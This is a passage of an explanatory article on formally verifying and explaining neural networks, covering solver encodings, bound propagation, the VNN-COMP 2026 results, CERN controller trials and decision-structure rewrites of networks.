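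For MNIST, the team trained machines of three sizes, which classified between 97.4% and 98.3% of test images correctly. They gave the solver 300 seconds for each of 200 images.

| Pixels that may flip | 500 clauses | 1,000 clauses | 2,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 settled, 171 robust | 200 settled, 184 robust | 200 settled, 184 robust |
| 3 | 162 settled, 45 robust | 57 settled, 29 robust | 7 settled, 5 robust |
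| 5 | 124 settled, 0 robust | 12 settled, 0 robust | 0 settled |

The first row did not require a solver. An image has only 784 variants with one flipped pixel, so a program could try them all almost instantly, which would be an equally valid proof. Up to three flips give about 80 million variants, which efficient code could probably also try in minutes. A solver becomes necessary at five flips, with about 2.4 trillion variants. There, it did not prove any image robust, but it found useful counterexamples for 124 images on the smallest machine.

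On a harder set of digits with pictures in the background, Przybysz and colleagues compared their Tsetlin machine with published results for a binary neural network. With one flip, the solver proved the Tsetlin machine robust on 145 of 200 images and the binary network on 138. With three flips, the counts were 14 and 20. The two teams used different computers and the models differed in accuracy, so the comparison shows only that neither type is clearly easier to prove robust.

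Tsetlin machines are often described as interpretable because a person can read their clauses. The film-review machines in the same experiments had 1,000 clauses, averaging between 173 and 225 conditions each. Anyone can check whether one of these clauses applies to a review, but few people would call the whole machine transparent. Two of the machines had the same settings and test accuracy (82.53%), but the solver showed that they were not equivalent. They gave different outputs for one of 100 unaltered reviews.

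### From the network to the plant around it

All the nets so far represent what happens inside a learning system. Petri nets can also represent the tanks, vehicles and people around that system, which is closer to their original purpose. The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is investing in one type, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net (SDCPN). The software company HASH, which leads part of the programme, explains these nets in a post in Ink & Switch's online notebook.

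An SDCPN adds four things to an ordinary Petri net. Tokens carry data, as in other coloured nets. Enabled transitions fire after random delays. The data change continuously while a token waits in a place, following a differential equation. That equation may also contain random noise:

dx = f(x, p) dt + σ(x, p) dB

Here x is the token's data, such as a liquid level, and p stands for fixed constants. The function f gives the trend, B is a random process such as Brownian motion, and σ sets the strength of the noise.

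Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets in the early 2000s at the National Aerospace Laboratory in the Netherlands. They wanted to estimate the probability of a mid-air collision, which depends on both the continuous motion of aircraft and the discrete decisions of pilots, controllers and automatic systems. Collisions are too rare to count in tests, and plain simulation would need billions of runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. Analysts therefore use methods that steer the simulation towards dangerous situations and correct the estimate for this steering. The mathematical structure of SDCPNs supports such methods.

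### A tank that can never be refilled

HASH's main example begins with an ordinary Petri net that models a supplier keeping a customer's tank stocked with liquid nitrogen. The tank can hold 54 units and starts with 42. The customer draws nitrogen from it, and some boils off because heat leaks in through the walls. A tanker brings 12 units at a time and unloads only if there is room for all 12.

In the first version, the supplier orders when the level falls to 15 units, and at most two loads can be on order. The level after a delivery therefore never exceeds 15 + 24 = 39 units, so the tank never fills up and its relief valve never has to open.

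In the second version, the supplier orders after every 8 units that the customer draws. This seems sensible, since the supplier replaces what the customer uses, but the count ignores boil-off. The following run is possible:

| Event | Liquid in tank | Units counted since last order | Loads on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| The customer draws 7 units | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| 35 units boil off | 0 | 7 | 0 |

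At this point no transition can fire. The customer can't draw from an empty tank, so the count never reaches 8, the supplier never orders, and no tanker comes. A reachability check finds this deadlock without any information about speeds or probabilities.

Boil-off could empty the tank if the factory closed for a holiday. In a later, timed version of the model, an average of 0.16 units boil off each hour. At that rate, a tank holding 42 units would be empty in about 11 days, and the supply system could not restart. The ordinary net shows this possibility because it makes no assumption about rates. A simulation with constant rates would almost certainly miss it. The customer in the timed model draws an average of 0.80 units an hour, and if both rates applied without interruption, the chance of losing 35 units before the eighth draw would be about 5 × 10⁻²¹.

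Estimating how often something happens does require rates. HASH's timed version has two customers and one tanker. The busier customer reorders when it has 16 units left, enough for about 17 hours. If the tanker has just set out for the other customer, it may need 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the busier customer. That takes 19 hours, so the busier customer's tank runs dry. How often this happens in the model depends partly on how it represents journey times. If they are exponentially distributed with a mean of 6 hours, 8% of journeys take less than half an hour, which is unrealistic for a lorry. The full SDCPN instead gives each tanker token a realistic journey time and counts it down.

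HASH acknowledges that once tokens carry real numbers, a tool can no longer list all the reachable states, so the proofs that work for the ordinary net don't apply directly. Extending formal guarantees to such models is an open research problem and one of ARIA's reasons for funding the work. For now, an SDCPN mostly provides estimated probabilities, although some properties can still be proved using totals that the arcs conserve.

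### What the plant model leaves open about the network

If a neural network takes over the ordering, the simplest way to include it is as code on a transition, which the simulator runs whenever a decision is due. The network remains as opaque as before, and the simulation tests it only in the situations that happen to arise.

Another option is to leave the network out and let the order transition fire at any time. Anything that can't happen in this model can't happen with any network, so the network doesn't need to be verified against it. For example, the tank can't be overfilled because the tanker unloads only when there is room, and liquid and empty space always add up to 54 units. But an unnecessary order at the start would fill the tank from 42 to 54 units and open the relief valve, and a network that never ordered would leave the customer without nitrogen.

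A plant model can exclude such behaviour only if it includes an assumption about the network. For example, the assumption might be that the network orders whenever the level is 15 or below and nothing is on order, and doesn't order when the level is higher. Such an assumption is the most useful thing a plant model can contribute to verification because it turns a vague safety goal into a specification, but it doesn't prove that the network meets that specification.

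Using an error rate instead of a firm assumption is risky. The collision models described human operators and procedural automation, and HASH calls the controller "the only difference" between that problem and ARIA's, but the difference may be large. A tired human controller's mistakes can be modelled roughly as random events with some frequency, whereas a trained network repeats its mistakes whenever the same input recurs. If it misjudges tanks at low pressure, for example, its mistakes will all come in the same cold week, at every site. A model that spread them evenly over the year could badly underestimate the chance that several customers run out together.

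In the simplest gas model, testing every possible input could be enough to verify the network, because there are only 165 (55 levels, each with zero, one or two loads on order). With real-valued levels, pressures and temperatures, the proof has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once, and the plant model cannot do that for the network's own arithmetic.

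## Checking networks as logical and arithmetic constraints

Constraint-based verifiers can check whole ranges of inputs at once. An engineer writes the network as a list of conditions linking its inputs, hidden values and outputs, adds a description of the forbidden behaviour, and passes the list to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, so a result of "satisfiable" means that the network can misbehave. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the result is "unsatisfiable" and the specification holds for every input in the chosen set. Newcomers can easily read these two terms the wrong way round.

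### The exclusive-or network as a formula

The exclusive-or network's three logical conditions follow directly from its weights. Let a and b stand for the two inputs, with true again meaning +1. A binary neuron without a bias outputs +1 when at least half of its inputs match their weights, because its sum is 2k − n for k matches among n inputs. With two inputs, one match is enough, so every neuron in the exclusive-or network is a logical "or". The weights into the first hidden neuron are −1 and +1, which match when a is false or b is true. The other two neurons work the same way:

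h₁ = ¬a ∨ b

h₂ = a ∨ ¬b

y = ¬h₁ ∨ ¬h₂ = ¬(h₁ ∧ h₂)

Substituting the first two conditions into the third gives y = (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b), which is exclusive or. This network is small enough for algebra to recover a rule that is hard to see in the weights. A large network rarely has a formula short enough to read, but a solver can work on the constraints without one.

Most SAT solvers require clauses, which are conditions joined by "or". The equation for h₁ becomes three of them: h₁ ∨ a, h₁ ∨ ¬b, and ¬h₁ ∨ ¬a ∨ b. The whole network takes nine clauses. To prove that equal inputs never give +1, the engineer adds the opposite, namely that a equals b and y is true. The solver then has two cases to try:

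1. If a is true, b must be true. The clause h₁ ∨ ¬b now forces h₁ to be true, and h₂ ∨ ¬a forces h₂ to be true. But then y must be false, which contradicts the added condition.
2. If a is false, b must be false. The clauses h₁ ∨ a and h₂ ∨ b again force both hidden neurons to be true, with the same contradiction.

No counterexample exists, so the property is proved. Testing the two pairs of equal inputs would have taken no more work, but in larger networks one contradiction can rule out a huge number of inputs. If a neuron reads 784 black-and-white pixels and 392 of them already match their weights, its output is +1 whatever the other 392 pixels are, so one step covers 2³⁹² images. Modern solvers also store the cause of each contradiction as a new clause, so they don't repeat it elsewhere in the search.

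### SAT solvers for larger binary networks

Narodytska and colleagues applied this approach to networks with several hundred neurons in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018), giving the solver up to 300 seconds for each image of a handwritten digit. The difficult part of the translation is counting matches. They did this with the same kind of extra variables that Przybysz and colleagues later used to count votes in a Tsetlin machine. One neuron with 784 inputs can need about 300,000 of these variables (784 × 392).

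In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard changed a SAT solver so that it treats "at least k of these n" as a single constraint and keeps a running count. They also trained their networks to have many zero weights, which leaves fewer inputs to count. This let them verify convolutional networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verifiers could verify real-valued networks of the same shape. Part of the speedup came from using networks that are easy to verify, so that part would not carry over to a binarized network trained only for accuracy.

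Larger binary networks were among the hardest cases in the 2026 verification competition. Tools had to check 45 robustness specifications for three traffic-sign recognition networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, no tool proved any of the specifications. The best tool found counterexamples to 36, and the next two found counterexamples to 22 and one. At most nine of the specifications can therefore be true, so the lack of proofs is mainly due to the networks not being robust and is only weak evidence about the tools. None of the entrants was a specialised Boolean solver like Jia and Rinard's.

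### Two phases and a switch

Real-valued networks need arithmetic as well as logic. A rectified linear unit with pre-activation s and output h = max(0, s) has two phases:

(s ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (s ≥ 0 and h = s)

An SMT solver accepts this condition directly. Everything else in such a network is a weighted sum, so once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the problem is linear and standard software can solve it quickly. The problem is hard because there are so many possible combinations of phases.

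Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a switch δ, which must be 0 or 1. If s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the conditions are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force h to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal s when δ = 1. A neuron whose pre-activation can't change sign over the chosen inputs is called stable and needs no switch. Much of a verifier's work is finding narrow ranges for s, because each neuron it shows to be stable removes a choice of δ.

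### Bounds and branching in a small example

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The network's output f(x) is 0 for negative inputs, equals x from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 above that, like a valve command that stops at fully open. Suppose the specification requires f(x) ≤ 1.2 for every x from −2 to 2.

Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron's value. The first hidden neuron, h₁, lies between 0 and 2, and the second, h₂, lies between 0 and 1. So h₁ − h₂ is at most 2 − 0 = 2, which doesn't prove the specification. This bound is too high because it combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, but h₁ reaches 2 only at x = 2, where h₂ is 1.

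Linear bounds keep some of the connection between neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the standard ones for a neuron that is not stable:

αs ≤ h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

Here the upper bound for h₁ is (x + 2)/2 and the lower bound for h₂ is α(x − 1), so

f(x) ≤ (x + 2)/2 − α(x − 1)

Setting α = ½ cancels the terms in x, leaving f(x) ≤ 1.5. This is much better than the bound of 2, but still not enough, and no other α gives a tighter bound.

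Branch and bound splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. The natural split is at x = 0, where h₁ changes phase. For x from −2 to 0, both neurons output 0, so f(x) = 0. For x from 0 to 2, h₁ equals x exactly, and choosing α = 1 for the other neuron gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Both parts satisfy the specification, which completes the proof.

| Method | Highest output it allows | Result for f(x) ≤ 1.2 |
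|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | Unknown |
| Linear bounds | 1.5 | Unknown |
| Linear bounds after one split | 1 | Proved |

If the specification had been f(x) ≤ 0.9, splitting could never have proved it, because it is false at x = 1. Testing that input would have refuted it immediately. Most tools therefore begin with a quick search for counterexamples, often using gradients, which are also used to train networks, to find inputs that move the output towards violating the specification.

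Splitting takes a lot of computation because each further split can double the number of parts. Another remedy is to bound several neurons together. In the example, the condition h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1 would prove the specification without splitting. Such conditions take time to compute, so Shmuel and Katz generate them only for a few neurons, chosen with rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split. Adding their method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more robustness queries on MNIST networks and reduced the running time by 17%.

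Reachability tools push the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the resulting set of outputs contains anything forbidden. The tool in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) represents these sets as a centre point plus weighted directions, with linear limits on the weights. An exact analysis cuts the set wherever a neuron changes phase. In the example, it would produce three pieces, for x from −2 to 0, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. Large networks produce too many pieces, so the tool uses a single larger set that encloses them all.

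The same representation can cover uncertain weights. Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer of an MNIST network vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. They proved the classification would stay the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 using an earlier method. The other 31 images are undecided because the sets enclosing the network's possible outputs included a wrong answer that the network might never give.

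### ACAS Xu from days to seconds

The best-known test of these methods is a family of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One specification requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

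*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced an SMT solver of the same name and ten specifications for these networks. The solver first looks for a solution to the linear conditions alone, ignoring the link between each neuron's pre-activation and its output. It then repairs the neurons whose values violate that link, and treats a neuron's two phases as separate cases only if the repairs keep failing. The benchmark now applies four of the specifications to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues note that the original runs took from seconds to days and some did not finish.

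In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per instance, and three tools settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took between one and three seconds for most proofs and about a third of a second for most counterexamples. One of the hardest proofs took it 12.9 seconds, while NeuralSAT took 43 and nnenum 67, and most other tools failed to complete it. Graphics processors account for some of the progress since 2017, but nnenum settled 183 instances without one, so better algorithms must account for much of it too.

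The 47 counterexamples show that the networks violate the specifications as the researchers wrote them, but an engineer would still have to decide whether each violation would be dangerous in flight.

### The 2026 competition

ACAS Xu was one of 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, which had 3,373 instances and thirteen tools. A tool could earn up to 100 points on each benchmark, scored relative to the best tool on it. α,β-CROWN led with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed only seven tools for that year.

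The winner combines the methods from the small example on a much larger scale. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tunes the α of every unstable neuron by gradient ascent, and splits neurons when the bounds aren't tight enough. On smaller networks it can also call a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT calculates bounds in a similar way and adds the clause learning of SAT solvers.

Developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool, running mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 instances, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result for it in the main track.

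The table gives results for ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Databases and video streaming (NN4Sys) | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 | 184 |
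| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 16 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 158 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 178 |
| Small images, short time limit (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 152 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 111 |
| Binary traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 22 |

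The winner settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, the largest network, which has 138 million parameters. Some of these specifications allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN didn't settle 77 of their 200 instances. The transformers contain products and other operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines.

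The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but any false claims would probably have gone undetected because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample. The organisers penalised ACT ten times for incorrect results in other benchmarks.

The success rates also depend on how the instances were selected. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the designers left out images that a basic method could verify, so the tools would do better on an ordinary sample. But a deliberately minimal entrant, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the main track.

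One benchmark shows more clearly how verification performs on a complete test set. Its six image classifiers were trained to be easier to prove robust. Before the competition, the designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the 60,000 runs reached the limit. The narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 66.0%. The wider network classified more images correctly (85.4%), but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer (60.3%), and more than twice as many runs timed out.

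For 2026 the organisers also adopted a richer specification language, in which one statement can refer to several networks or several runs of the same network. An engineer can now ask directly whether two networks ever differ by more than a given amount. In a smaller track that used this language, four tools refuted all 50 specifications in a benchmark on monotonicity in ACAS Xu. Monotonicity means that increasing an input either never decreases the output or never increases it, so a counterexample consists of two inputs.

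### Neural controllers at CERN

*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of several of these methods on an industrial controller at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider can use model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the plant and picks the best action. Engineers trained a neural network to approximate the predictive controller and wrote it as code for a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves.

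CERN's *BE ICS activities* lists the four methods the team compared: the neural network verifier nnenum, the general-purpose solver Z3, CERN's own PLCverif, and ordinary testing. PLCverif is a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of other software. CERN first released it internally in 2019 to check the PLC programs behind its safety and control systems (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). The files published as *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023) include the PLC code and a C version for another model checker, CBMC.

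A neural network verifier such as nnenum analyses the network's design, whereas a model checker can analyse the code that will run in the plant and so catch mistakes made in translating the design into code. But Fink and colleagues conclude from the literature and from CERN's experience that model checking is unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs, because the parameters create an enormous number of states and floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to analyse exactly. In their comparison of methods, they give it the lowest rating for scalability.

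For one of the cooling-tower properties, the engineers wanted to know whether the network can ever command a fan speed within a certain range. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so an engineer may have to give the tool the opposite claim, in this case that every input gives a speed outside the range. A counterexample is then the hoped-for result, because it is an input for which the fan runs at a speed within the range. A proof would mean that the controller never uses part of the fan's capacity.

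A requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C" is harder to check because it also involves the system that the network controls. Each output changes the temperature, which changes the next input. Fink and colleagues describe two main approaches. A tool can follow the set of possible states for a fixed number of steps, but this proves nothing about later steps. Or the engineer can look for a set of safe states that the system never leaves. If every temperature from 20°C to 60°C leads, one step later, to a temperature in that range, then by induction a system that starts in the range stays there forever. A verifier can check this single step like any other property if it can also handle the system's equations.

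The competition included such problems in one benchmark, which covered control tasks with two to six state variables. Its designers built the plant's behaviour and the safety condition into the network file. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. The remaining difficulty for an engineer is finding a suitable set of states and a plant model accurate enough for the proof to be useful.

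CERN is also studying the robustness of a network for aligning the crystals that help clean the collider's beam, and has begun formally checking another that estimates parameters for radiation monitors. These projects are still in the research stage.

### How much a proof or counterexample explains

A verifier returns one of three answers: a counterexample, a statement that none exists, or "unknown". The second is the most valuable for safety but usually the least informative, since most tools report it as a single word. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs that another program can check as a long-term goal. Such a proof would give the user more reason to trust the answer, but not necessarily more insight into the network.

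For a small network, the steps of a proof can be a good explanation of why the network works. The proof that equal inputs never give +1 uses only five of the nine clauses. Four of them force both hidden neurons to be true whenever the inputs are equal, and the fifth makes the output false when both are true. The proof that f(x) ≤ 1.2 has two cases, both easy to follow. A proof for an image classifier may have many thousands of cases, each relying on bounds for thousands of neurons, and would be no easier to read than the weights.

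A counterexample is more concrete, since running the network on it produces the same values that a causal trace records. But it doesn't show which part of the network to fix. At x = 1 the small network violates f(x) ≤ 0.9. The engineer could correct this by moving the second neuron's threshold from 1 to 0.9 or by multiplying both output weights by 0.9, and the counterexample gives no reason to choose one repair over the other.

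Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real input. In the sentence-classification benchmark, another program turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each box in the specification surrounds the lists for several versions of a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. The tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point inside a box may not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample therefore shows that the classifier fails somewhere in the box, but not whether a user could trigger the failure.

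Engineers can get better explanations from solvers by choosing better queries. Kar and colleagues used many solver queries about one image to compute sets of pixels that guarantee its classification whatever the other pixels are. Exact reachability can go further and return every input that breaks a specification. For f(x) ≤ 0.9, it would return "all x above 0.9", a rule that a person can read and compare with the requirement. With hundreds of inputs, the result would usually be a very long list of regions, each with its own set of inequalities.

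## Rewriting a network as a decision structure or a set of rules

A decision structure organizes a network's regions with a series of yes-or-no tests. A reader starts at the top with an input, follows the answers, and arrives at the output or at a short formula for it. Some decision structures compute exactly the same function as the network, but others only approximate it, as do most of the rules researchers have extracted from networks. A proof about an approximation does not automatically apply to the network.

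### Linear regions

A network of rectified linear units computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant as long as no neuron changes phase. Each combination of phases that occurs covers a region of the input space, so the function consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron changes phase along a straight line. A new line that crosses m others has m + 1 segments, and each segment cuts one region in two. The first line therefore adds one region, the second adds up to two, and so on, so n lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, give the general bound for n neurons on d inputs:

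C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

The bound is 211 for 20 neurons and two inputs, and 2,369,936 for 50 neurons and five inputs. There are far more combinations of phases (about a million and about 10¹⁵, respectively), but most never occur. If there are no more neurons than inputs, however, the formula gives 2ⁿ and every combination can occur.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in the literature. One of its examples, a network with six hidden neurons, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. For instance, some definitions merge neighbouring regions that share a formula, while others count regions that are only a line or a point. Published counts are therefore comparable only when they use the same definition.

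### Typed affine decision structures

In *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (2023), Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues at TU Dortmund turn these regions into a typed affine decision structure, which people and programs can search. Each inner node tests a linear inequality in the inputs, and each leaf holds an affine function, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. "Typed" means that the numbers of inputs and outputs must match when combining two structures.

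Their main example is a real-valued version of exclusive or, with inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

To build the structure, a program runs the network with formulas in place of numbers:

1. The pre-activations of the two hidden neurons are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁.
2. The first neuron becomes the test x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. On the "yes" branch its output is x₁ − x₂, and on the "no" branch it is 0.
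3. The second neuron becomes the test x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, which the program adds to both branches.
4. At the end of each path, the program adds the two outputs.

This gives four paths. No input can fail both tests, and an input passes both only if x₁ = x₂, where the output is 0. One test is therefore enough. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, and otherwise it is x₂ − x₁. The general bound allows four regions for two neurons and two inputs, but here there are only two because both neurons change phase along the same line.

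The resulting decision structure contains no hidden neurons. A Petri net translation keeps a place for every intermediate value, so it is better suited to following a single run. The decision structure is closer to what Creel calls functional transparency, because readers can see the rule itself, at least when the rule is this short.

Programs can also add, subtract and compose these structures, which allows an exact comparison of two networks f and g. The expression

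max(0, f − g − ε) + max(0, g − f − ε)

is zero wherever the networks differ by at most ε, and positive everywhere else. Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks on the exclusive-or task and computed this expression as a decision structure. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 only in eight regions near the centre of the square, far from the four corners that define the task. When the team turned the outputs into classes with a threshold of 0.5, the networks agreed in the centre and disagreed mainly along the borders between the classes.

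Chan and colleagues hope to find where two networks diverge by comparing causal traces. For networks this small, the Dortmund method already finds every input on which their outputs differ, although it does not show which neurons cause the difference.

### Affinitree and the size of the trees

*Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) describes Affinitree, an open-source tool that builds such structures as trees, one layer at a time. Its main task is to remove impossible paths before later layers add branches below them. The conditions on a path are all linear inequalities, so linear programming, a standard method, can determine whether any input satisfies them.

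For each node that some input can reach, the tool stores one such input. The branch this input takes at the node's test must be possible, so only the other branch needs a new calculation, which halves the work.

Schlüter tested the method on 3,000 networks trained on six datasets. Impossible paths occurred in every architecture and became more common in deeper layers. In the first hidden layer, they occurred only when the layer had more neurons than inputs, as the bound on regions predicts.

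In a larger example, a network with eight inputs and four hidden layers of ten neurons predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with 83.5% accuracy on the test set. Branching on all 40 neurons would give about 10¹² paths. Schlüter built one tree with recorded sex fixed as male and another with it fixed as female, then subtracted one from the other to find every region where the prediction depends on recorded sex. The table also includes two networks for handwritten digits from *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023). These networks take as input two or six numbers computed from each image instead of its 784 pixels.

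| Network | Inputs covered | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Income, recorded sex male | Typical people | 81,803 |
| Income, recorded sex female | Typical people | 10,789 |
| Income, difference between the two | Typical people | 808,713 |
| Digits, two numbers per image | Surroundings of one image | 51 |
| Digits, six numbers per image | Surroundings of one image | about 4,600 |

"Typical" here means within one standard deviation of the average on every numeric feature. The trees have fewer than 10¹² paths partly because they leave out unusual people, so they can't be used to prove anything about those people.

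Changing only the recorded sex would change the prediction for about 13% of the people in the test set. Running the network twice on each record would give the same number, but the tree also gives the exact boundaries of the regions where this change matters. For one person, Schlüter varied age and weekly working hours and kept everything else fixed. The prediction depended on recorded sex in 72% of the resulting area.

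These two-dimensional slices are the part of the output that people can read. A tree with 81,803 nodes is exact and open to inspection, but it is easier for a program to search than for a person to read, because each test is an inequality that may involve all the inputs and a path may contain dozens of these tests.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary neural network can be rewritten as a binary decision diagram. Each node tests one yes-or-no input, every path tests the inputs in the same order, and the diagram stores identical parts only once. With a fixed order, each function has only one fully reduced diagram, so two networks compute the same function exactly when their diagrams are identical.

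For a binary neuron that requires at least k matches among n inputs, the diagram only has to record the number of matches so far, so it needs at most k(n − k + 1) nodes. A neuron that requires at least 392 matches among 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, but its diagram needs at most 154,056 nodes.

The diagram also makes counting easy. Consider a neuron that requires two matches among three inputs, and work out, from the bottom up, what share of the inputs below each node gives +1:

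- With one match so far and one input left, the share is ½.
- With one match after the first input, a second match settles the matter and a mismatch leaves a share of ½, so the average is ¾.
- With no match after the first input, the same reasoning gives an average of ½ and 0, which is ¼.
- At the top, the average of ¾ and ¼ is ½, so 4 of the 8 inputs give +1.

A program needs only one pass through the diagram to count the inputs on which the network fails, however many inputs the diagram represents. A SAT solver normally returns a single counterexample, which does not show whether the network fails on one image in a region or on half of them.

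*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) joins the diagrams of individual neurons into one diagram for each output class, covering all inputs within a chosen number of pixel flips of a given image. The tool handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs. It was 5 to 1,340 times faster than a method that estimates the count with a SAT solver. An earlier method, which built the diagram mostly by querying the network from outside, handled only about five hidden neurons and 64 inputs.

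An engineer can also use the diagrams to count how many altered images fall into each wrong class, which matters if some confusions are more dangerous than others. The tool can also find the largest number of flips that keeps the share of misclassified images below a limit. To explain a classification, it lists minimal sets of input values that guarantee the class, and values that every input in that class shares. For the neuron with three inputs, any two matches guarantee +1, but no single match is essential. If the region includes only inputs whose third value does not match, both other matches become essential.

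Zhang and colleagues suggest that such counts could support probabilistic guarantees for safety standards. That requires a further assumption about how likely each altered image is, because a count weights them all equally, whereas a dirty lens or failing sensor makes some alterations far more likely than others.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled two digit classifiers into a related kind of diagram. Both networks were very accurate, but their robustness differed greatly. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) reports that, on average over all possible inputs, changing the first network's decision took 11.77 pixel flips, compared with 3.62 for the second. The first network's diagram had 3,653 edges and the second's had 440, so the network with the simpler diagram was more fragile. Most possible inputs look like noise,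 so these averages may not reflect robustness on real digits.

*QVIP* (2022) notes that decision diagrams can hardly be extended from binary networks to networks that use several bits per number, because there are too many possible values.

### Approximate rules and trees

Exact structures become too large for many networks, so another line of research extracts short, approximate models instead. Researchers usually measure success by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the extracted model and the network give the same answer.

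Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted rules of the form "at least m of these n conditions". Their method groups weights of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. Suppose an alarm neuron takes input from three sensors, A, B and C, each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off. Their weights are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and the alarm sounds if the weighted sum is at least 1.95. After averaging, every weight is 1.0, and the rule becomes "sound the alarm if at least two sensors are on". The rule gives the same result as the original neuron on seven of the eight possible inputs. They differ when only B and C are on, because the original weights add up to 1.9, which is too low to sound the alarm.

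Towell and Shavlik reported that their rules came close to the accuracy of the original networks. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence than high fidelity that the rules describe the network, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases.

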